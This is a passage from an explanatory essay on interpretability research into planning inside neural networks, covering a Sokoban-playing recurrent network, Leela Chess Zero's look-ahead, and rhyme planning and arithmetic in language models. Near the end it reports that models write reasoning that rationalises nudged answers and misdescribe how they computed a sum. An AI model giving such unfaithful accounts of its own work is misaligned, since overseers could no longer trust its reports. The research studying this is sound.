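If the two values start at 0.52 and 0.48, the next pairs are 0.54 and 0.46, then 0.58 and 0.42, 0.66 and 0.34, 0.82 and 0.18, and finally 1 and 0. The gap doubles each round until the values reach their limits, so a tiny lead decides the result. These numbers are invented, but the real network behaves similarly. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, both were visible at first, and one suppressed the other within a couple of steps. When the researchers set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

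To check that the path channels carry the plan, the researchers erased what chosen channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board. These channels could still respond to the board but could no longer hold a plan from one move to the next. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

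The researchers also edited channels directly and counted how often the network took a different action that they had chosen:

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels that cover the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and player path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Player path channels | 53.2% |
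| Box directions, using the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
| Player directions, using the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

The first two scores are unsurprising because those channels lie just before the output. The box-channel scores are more important because those channels hold the route. Player channels matter only while the player isn't pushing a box, and the researchers included the other cases, which lowered the player-channel score.

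### Larger levels

If the network builds routes in this way, it may fail on larger boards because the two ends of a route never meet. The original output layer accepts only a 10-by-10 board, so the researchers replaced it with a small probe that works at any size. In the 2024 study, this altered network was tested on levels from an outside collection. It solved 221 of the 486 that fitted the original size, but only 64 of the 484 that were larger in both dimensions. In one 40-by-40 level, the activation along a route faded after 10 to 15 squares, before the two ends could meet.

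Taufeeque and colleagues then multiplied the kernels that maintain the network's internal state by 1.2, without retraining. The routes held their strength for longer and the network solved the 40-by-40 level. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix reports that 1.2 worked and that at 1.4 the route got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere on the board changed chaotically.

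Simple arithmetic makes both results plausible. Suppose that a route's activation keeps 80 per cent of its strength with each new square. After 15 squares, it has $0.8^{15}$, about 3.5 per cent, of its original strength. Multiplying the fraction kept by 1.2 gives 0.96, which leaves about 54 per cent after the same distance. Multiplying it by 1.4 gives 1.12, so the activation grows with distance, and the negative values that should prune a bad route have to counteract a signal that sustains itself. The real network is more complicated, but changing one kind of kernel did fix the failure that the researchers' account had identified.

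### Simple dynamics on an internal map

No single operation in this process resembles a planner. Activation spreads to neighbouring squares, opposing activations cancel, and the pattern settles. Heat in a metal bar also spreads and settles. The kernels act locally, although the network also shares some pooled information across the board. The miniature competition follows a gradient, since its update is one step of hill-climbing on $(a-b)^2/4$ with step size 1, but nothing in it represents the state in which one direction has won.

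The difference is that these dynamics run on an internal representation of the board. A segment that runs into a dead end moves no box and wastes only computing time, like a bad step in simulated annealing. The kernels also contain part of a model of the game, because they encode which square a box reaches when it moves in a given direction and prevent moves into walls. The same local spreading would be useless for planning if it ran over something that didn't correspond to the board.

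This is good evidence for the component claim, at least for this network. Researchers found the local mechanisms, and disabling them damaged planning in the expected ways, with routes going through walls or two incompatible routes surviving together. But "simple dynamics" describes these components better than "hill-climbing" does. Extending a segment by a square doesn't raise a measured score for the route, and a growing segment may lead to a dead end. Probes show that routes get closer to the network's eventual play as it computes, but a route can match later play without being a good one.

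The network favours shorter routes, although no part of it computes which route is shorter. If both ends of a route grow by one square per round, a gap of six squares closes in three rounds and a gap of 12 closes in six. The shorter route connects first, gains strength and suppresses its rival. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by placing two partly built routes in the network's starting activations, one 13 squares long and the other seven. When each needed two more squares, the network chose the longer route, because it extended in a straight line and reached the target with higher activation. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter route needed two, the network chose the shorter route.

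Breadth-first search also chooses the route that reaches the goal first, so the network could still be searching when it chooses this way. However, breadth-first search is guaranteed to find a shortest route because it advances evenly in every direction, whereas the network favours straight lines and so only tends to find short routes.

### Whether this is a learned optimiser

The 2025 study concludes that agentic learned optimisers exist and that this network is one. The case for this network is stronger than it was for the regression networks. It represents alternative routes, selects between them before acting, and benefits from more time to do so. It also passes the hardest test from the grid example, since cutting the connections between two alternatives changes which of them survive.

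A year earlier, Taufeeque and colleagues, largely the same group, had concluded with low confidence that the network did not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value. They had looked for a stored value for each plan and found none, and the thinking time a level needed was unrelated to the number of positions A* had to examine. In the later work, the researchers answered part of this doubt by finding two routes active at once and a mechanism that picks one. They did not find a separate score for each route, and instead interpret the activations themselves as values.

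Interpreting the activations in the path channels as values is reasonable up to a point. In reinforcement learning, an action-value function estimates the future reward from taking a given action in a given position. In the path channels, targets act as sources of positive activation and obstacles as sources of negative activation. Both spread along routes, and the stronger direction wins, much as it would if activation stood for value. But each step reduces the reward by 0.1 points, so a 13-step route to a target should have a value 0.6 lower than a seven-step one, and the activations don't encode this difference. The competition between directions also has built-in biases, such as one towards "down" over "right" in an exact tie. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge both points and describe the mismatch with the training reward as benign.

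Whether the network meets the 2019 definition depends on how explicit an objective has to be. Its channels represent the locations of the targets, which is more than the regression networks had. But its preference for finishing quickly exists only in how fast activation spreads, and its apparent goal is hard to edit. In 2024, researchers used a probe to try to change which target the network would fill next, and this worked in at most 13.2 per cent of cases. This result isn't conclusive, because the probe may have picked up signals that only accompany the real one. Still, there is much better evidence that the network represents plans than that it represents an objective that scores them.

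It is also uncertain how far the result extends beyond this design. Nobody wrote a planner into the network, and Guez and colleagues describe its architecture as having only weak built-in biases, but its structure suits this kind of planning. Its activations form a map of the board, every kernel links neighbouring squares, and the same weights run repeatedly, so spreading activation along routes is close to the most natural thing for it to learn. A recurrent network with the same three layers and three repeats, but without the grid layout, solved 74 per cent of levels instead of 99.

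However, Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a ResNet, which has no loops, and preliminary signs in a network of the original design that plays a simplified Pac-Man. Four more networks of the original design, each trained from a different random start, developed path channels and extension kernels like those in the first, and most also had a clear pattern of competition between directions. The mechanism is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, though this result doesn't separate the influence of training from that of the shared design.

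The account of the mechanism is also incomplete. It doesn't explain how the network decides to leave one box and work on another, which it sometimes does in a way that saves steps. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can change which route the network chooses, for no apparent reason. Sokoban also suits this mechanism, because a box's route breaks up into moves between neighbouring squares. In a task where no map places the current state next to the state that follows an action, the network would have to learn to represent which states are neighbours before local spreading could work.

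## Look-ahead and learned habit in chess networks and language models

The spreading activation that finds routes for boxes in Sokoban won't carry over directly to chess, where a bishop can cross the board in one move and an opponent responds to every plan.

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. During a game, it combines the network with a tree search that engineers wrote. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies only the policy, which turns a position into a probability for every legal move in a single pass through 15 layers. Even without the search, the policy has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It has no loops, so any look-ahead has to happen within those 15 layers.

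### Future moves inside Leela

In one of their examples, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A rule against giving away knights would reject the knight move, but a network that represents the later rook move can use that to choose it.

Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third. To find positions like this, they started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, removed those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela itself solved. Their main method was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board where the winning move no longer works, then copied the activations for one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run. If the network's choice changed, those activations carried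 information that the choice depended on.

Leela treats each square as a token, which makes the results easy to interpret. In the knight example, the altered square mattered most in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late ones. Across all the puzzles, patching the third move's destination in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the right move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, patching the most sensitive other square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by an average of 0.55, which would lower 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

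Jenner and colleagues also found part of the route this information takes. Each attention layer has 24 heads, and each head moves information between squares in its own pattern. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. When the researchers set the single number controlling that transfer to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, the log odds of the right move fell by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads link squares that a knight, a bishop or a rook could move between. Blocking the ones that would show what the third move's piece does from its new square reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles tested. A simple probe could read off the third move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on a copy of the network with random weights.

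This counts as look-ahead because the network uses a representation of a later move to choose the current one. It doesn't yet show search, because Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several.

### Two lines of play

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined 609 positions that have two roughly equal winning lines, where Leela gives each line's first move a probability of about one half. Patching the destination square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. The head in layer 12 seemed to carry information back along each line separately.

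So the network represents alternatives, and what happens later in a line affects whether it chooses that line. But the evidence that it compares the alternatives is weaker than it looks, because the policy turns scores into probabilities that must add up to one. If two moves both score 2, each gets 50 per cent, and lowering one score to 1 raises the other move to 73 per cent without any other interaction between them. Two separate calculations that meet only in the output layer would produce Cruz's result. One could call that a very shallow parallel search or, as Barnett described his key-collecting agent, an output layer picking its highest number. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, also report that Leela reasons in parallel, and connect this with the design of its output layer.

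Cruz also extended the method to longer lines, where probes could still detect some trace of the seventh move, though accuracy dropped with distance. The mechanism depends heavily on the type of position. The layer-12 head matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the first piece landed, as in the knight example. When the first three moves all go to different squares, no single head has much effect. This affects how to read the 2024 numbers, because filtering had raised the share of puzzles with such a capture from 47 to 83 per cent.

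A look-ahead routine that works only for certain tactical patterns sounds like a heuristic. But Leela seems to handle the same pattern in the same way whether it occurs at moves one to three, three to five or five to seven, as a reusable procedure would. Cruz leaves open whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The two may be hard to separate here, since a learned pattern could determine when the routine runs while the routine itself computes what follows.

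### When habit overrides look-ahead

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found a way to read out the move that Leela would choose if it stopped at any given layer. Later layers played better. In a tournament between the layers, the readout after layer 5 had an Elo rating of 993, layer 11 had 1117, layer 13 had 1670 and the full network had 2268. Ratings start to rise steeply at about the depth where the layer-12 head passes information back from future moves.

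In one puzzle, Leela's top-ranked move changes from a greedy capture in the early layers to a check, then to a quiet rook move, and finally to the winning knight sacrifice. The late layers reorder the moves rather than refine an earlier ranking, since the middle layers' ranking of the legal moves has almost no correlation with the final one. The sequence is therefore poor evidence that heuristics grow into look-ahead. It also comes from a single pass through a finished network, so investigating whether look-ahead developed out of heuristics would require copies of Leela saved during training.

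The same readout revealed what Sandmann and colleagues call forgotten puzzles, in which an intermediate layer has the right move but the final output doesn't. Using nearly the same filters as the 2024 study, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, some as simple as checkmate in two, and 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching, the head experiment and the probes on the forgotten puzzles, and found look-ahead working much as usual. The probe found the third move with 79 per cent accuracy, against 90 per cent on solved puzzles. The forgotten puzzles differed in the kind of move they required. In 87 per cent of them the solution gives up material, and in 68 per cent the network played a quiet move instead. Most of the failures arise in the last feed-forward step, since 63 per cent of these puzzles are still solved just before it. The researchers attribute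 the failures to a learned preference for safe play.

To test this, they shifted the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The result supports their explanation, but with the same shift the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so some of the gain must come from making it more aggressive in general. That helps with puzzles because their answers are so often sacrifices.

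A habit of overriding look-ahead can be sensible on average, even if it sometimes overrides a correct calculation. Suppose that only one tempting sacrifice in 20 works, and that a network's look-ahead flags 90 per cent of the sound ones and 10 per cent of the unsound ones. Out of 1,000 sacrifices, it flags 45 sound ones and 95 unsound ones, so only about a third of the flagged sacrifices work. A network that declines every tempting sacrifice will usually be right, but it will fail every puzzle that needs one.

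In Leela, search therefore works alongside heuristics rather than replacing them. Both contribute to the same output, and they usually agree. On the puzzles Leela solves, the final layer helps the full engine. In rare positions the two conflict, and the heuristic can determine the move. This also makes failure a poor guide to what a network contains. Someone who watched only Leela's moves on the forgotten puzzles would wrongly conclude that it can't look two moves ahead.

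### Search that turns into habit

In Leela's training, as in AlphaGo Zero's, explicit search comes first and the quick response second, the reverse of the order that the word "precursor" suggests. The engine plays games against itself, choosing each move by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores continuations one at a time and returns more often to moves that the policy rates highly or that lead to positions with good predicted results. The predictions come from the network's second output, the value head. Training then adjusts the policy to match how often the search visited each move. If 800 visits split into 600, 150 and 50, the policy's targets for those three moves are 75, 19 and 6 per cent.

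But the search relies on an earlier version of the quick response. The network that Jenner and colleagues examined learned from an older model's search results. In the terms used earlier, training amortises a direct optimiser.

This limits how far Leela supports the claim that hill-climbing produces search. The Sokoban network learned only from rewards, whereas Leela was trained on the results of a search algorithm that people had written. Still, those results included only the share of visits each move received, not the lines the search had followed. Gradient descent had to produce its own method for matching them, and part of that method was look-ahead.

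Compressing a procedure needn't preserve its steps. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use "internalisation" for retraining a system to do in a few steps what used to take many, and they count AlphaGo Zero and Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program as examples. Their own experiments use simpler tasks, such as a counter that wraps round. If the counter has five states and starts at 0, the inputs 3, 4, 1 and 2 take it to 3, 2, 3 and 0. They first trained transformers to write down every state along the way, for up to 25 inputs. Then they gradually removed the written states from the training examples until the transformers gave the final state directly.

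Some of these networks had only four layers, so they can't have done 15 or more steps at one step per layer. Wide networks also internalised the task more reliably than deep ones with the same number of weights. A network can shorten the task by adding numbers in pairs, which takes four rounds for 16 inputs, because it can do all the additions in a round at once. But the shortcuts were less reliable on inputs whose totals were unusual for the training data, where accuracy fell as the written steps disappeared.

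This offers a possible reason why a policy distilled from search might be excellent on ordinary positions but unreliable on rare ones. But counting isn't search, so it doesn't show what happened to the tree search in Leela's training.

The same paper proves a result in the opposite direction, using the task of saying whether a hidden selection of bits contains an odd number of ones. Learning this directly from examples is computationally hard, but a simplified one-layer transformer can learn it with written steps and then internalise them. The slow, explicit procedure is then a precursor of the quick one in the producer sense, and hill-climbing alone would have struggled to find the quick one.

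### Planning a rhyme

A language model produces one token at a time, which seems to leave little room for planning. To finish a rhyming couplet, it could start the second line and look for a rhyme only near the end, or it could choose the last word first and then write a line that ends with it.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They broke the model's activations into features, patterns that each correspond roughly to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The line it then wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model changed the words before the rhyme so that the line led to "habit". They then injected one of two planned words, "rabbit" or "green", into 25 randomly chosen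 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. In the couplet they studied closely, steering changed the last word only when they applied it at the line break. They found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, which could mean that the model often chooses its rhymes without planning ahead or that their tools missed some plans.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) turned this example into a definition with two conditions. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model both to produce that word (forward planning) and to prepare the words before it (backward planning). Predicting a later word from the activations isn't enough, because a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict many tokens ahead but has nothing to plan. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise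 requires that removing a representation of the later word changes the text before it.

The simplest test requires a model to prepare for a single word. Someone who handles financial records is "an accountant", so the model has to choose "an" before it writes the noun. Hanna and Ameisen ran this test on five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest chose "an" correctly more than 80 per cent of the time. The largest model contained features for "accountant" that were active before the article, and switching them off made it worse at choosing "an". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had such features too, but fewer were active when the models made mistakes, and multiplying the features' strength by five corrected many of the errors. Most of the "accountant" feature's effect disappeared when the researchers froze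 everything between it and the output, so it mainly works through intermediate features about which article to write, rather than by favouring the token "an" directly.

The same models did much less planning on couplets. Features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line influenced the last word of the second, and swapping them for features of another sound made the larger models use the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen took the second lines written after the swap and removed the last word. The models were no more likely to produce the new rhyme after these lines than after the original ones. They keep track of the sound they need but do little to build the line towards it, and they retrieve the rhyme from the first line near the end of the second.

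The largest of the traced Qwen models sometimes had a feature for a specific word shortly before the word was due, such as "night" before "in the night". Steering models with features like this on the openings of simple stories produced suitable phrases, more often in larger models. Such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

### Whether planning grows with size

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared more than ten sizes of model from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three families, probes at the line break recovered more information about the coming rhyme as the models got larger. In ordinary text, the same kind of probe predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the signal is specific to the rhyming task and isn't a general habit of looking ahead.

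Then they patched the activations at the line break with activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme, in up to 63 per cent of samples. Patching the line break did almost nothing to the other models, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, even though the probes could detect the rhyme there. In Gemma, control over the rhyme passes from the last word of the first line to the line break at around layer 30, and five attention heads account for most of the transfer. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, with success rates ranging from 40 to 90 per cent, but the contrast between Gemma and the other models is clear.

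So the readable information grows with model size, but a larger model doesn't necessarily use it. Even in Gemma, the patching shows only that the model stores the rhyming sound at the line break. That sound constrains the ending, but the model might not have picked a word yet. Among these rhyme studies, the result for Claude 3.5 Haiku remains the clearest case of a model choosing a word and writing toward it. All of these models are small or older, so finding little planning in them is weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

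Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, so models acquire it only after they have exhausted simpler ways of reducing their loss. They also suggest that ordinary training on text does little to encourage planning, because it always supplies the correct earlier words, even where the model would have got them wrong. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own earlier outputs, which might encourage it to plan. On this account, heuristics would be a precursor of planning, at least in the sense of appearing first. But the evidence comes from separately trained models, so it can't show one developing into the other.

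### Competence without a single method

The Anthropic researchers also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the total is near 92. Another applies a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. The model doesn't carry a one or generate and test candidate answers. Sandmann and colleagues cite a similar finding by Nikankin and colleagues, who concluded that language models do arithmetic with an ensemble of heuristics instead of a general algorithm.

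This is close to what *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted, and it weakens any argument that infers search from competence. The heuristics are, however, more general than a list of memorised sums. The component for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted end times in a table of astronomical measurements, which contained no instruction to add. A modest number of reusable parts can cover a large range of cases, an advantage that Hubinger and colleagues attributed only to search in their model.

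The same model thus plans some of its rhymes but uses heuristics for arithmetic. Hanna and Ameisen similarly describe planning in the Qwen models as piecemeal, because different tasks use different circuits and a model may plan in one task but not another, depending on how much each task affects its loss.

### Search written out as text

Everything so far concerns activations, which don't appear in a model's output. A reasoning model can also use the text it writes before answering as memory. It might try one method, reach a contradiction and start again, with the failed attempt still in its context. Each forward pass could then be quite simple. A model able to label only one square per pass could still run breadth-first search on the five-by-five grid by writing down 22 numbers.

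Training these models also involves a search. As Sandmann and colleagues describe it, the model samples several complete chains of reasoning for a problem, a checker marks the final answers, and training makes the tokens in successful chains more likely. The developers' training loop therefore compares whole chains. As with Leela, the results end up in the network's weights. However, Leela's search can correct a poor initial estimate by passing value estimates back up the tree, while this method depends on sampling a complete success. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 16 will contain a success only 1.6 per cent of the time, and the model learns nothing about that problem from the other batches. A bias like Leela's against sacrifices could therefore persist for a long time.

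It is harder to establish whether a reasoning model compares alternatives at run time than its text suggests. *What's the plan?* (2026) cites a finding by Turpin and colleagues that models nudged toward a wrong answer often write reasoning that justifies it, and notes that newer reasoning models do this too. In such cases, the model must have been considering the answer before it wrote the argument. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, a method it hadn't used. A passage in which a model appears to weigh two approaches and drop one could be equally misleading.

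It could also be what it appears to be. In the counter experiments, the transformers did rely on the states they wrote down, and needed further training before they could manage without them. Counting phrases like "let me try another way" won't distinguish the two cases. It would help to intervene on the text, as Bush and colleagues did on the Sokoban network's routes. One could delete an abandoned attempt, or change the reason for abandoning it, and see whether the model still reaches the same answer.

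### One objective or many

Leela's value head, which predicts the result of the game, looks very much like a represented objective. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, it gave the position after the right move a higher chance of winning than the position after the move the policy chose. The network could have scored those two moves correctly, but its policy didn't choose by that score. The complete engine does use the score, and with enough search it finds the right move. It therefore meets the 2019 definition of an optimiser, though only because engineers wrote the search.

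For the policy alone, researchers can find moves in the activations, such as the rook's arrival on h4, but they haven't found a quantity there that measures how good a move would be and determines the choice. The steering experiment changed how much weight the network gave to threats and king safety, as one would expect if its decisions combine several partial preferences. A stronger test would be whether changing one internal setting makes the network look ahead just as competently toward a different goal, such as losing as fast as possible.

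Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closer to passing such a test in the rhyme experiments. When "rabbit" was replaced with "green", it often wrote a sensible line that led to the new ending. By Flint's measure, that makes it easy to retarget, but the goal lasts for only one line of verse. Steering a single rhyme can't show whether a model has a lasting objective that selects among thousands of such temporary goals or has only the temporary goals.

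Written reasoning often states a goal, usually one taken from the user's request, but the research on rationalised answers shows that the stated reasons may not be the ones that determine the outcome. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a hidden goal might never show up in any single word. They propose tracing the causes of broader actions, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion. Researchers would first have to find the pattern of activations that corresponds to the action.
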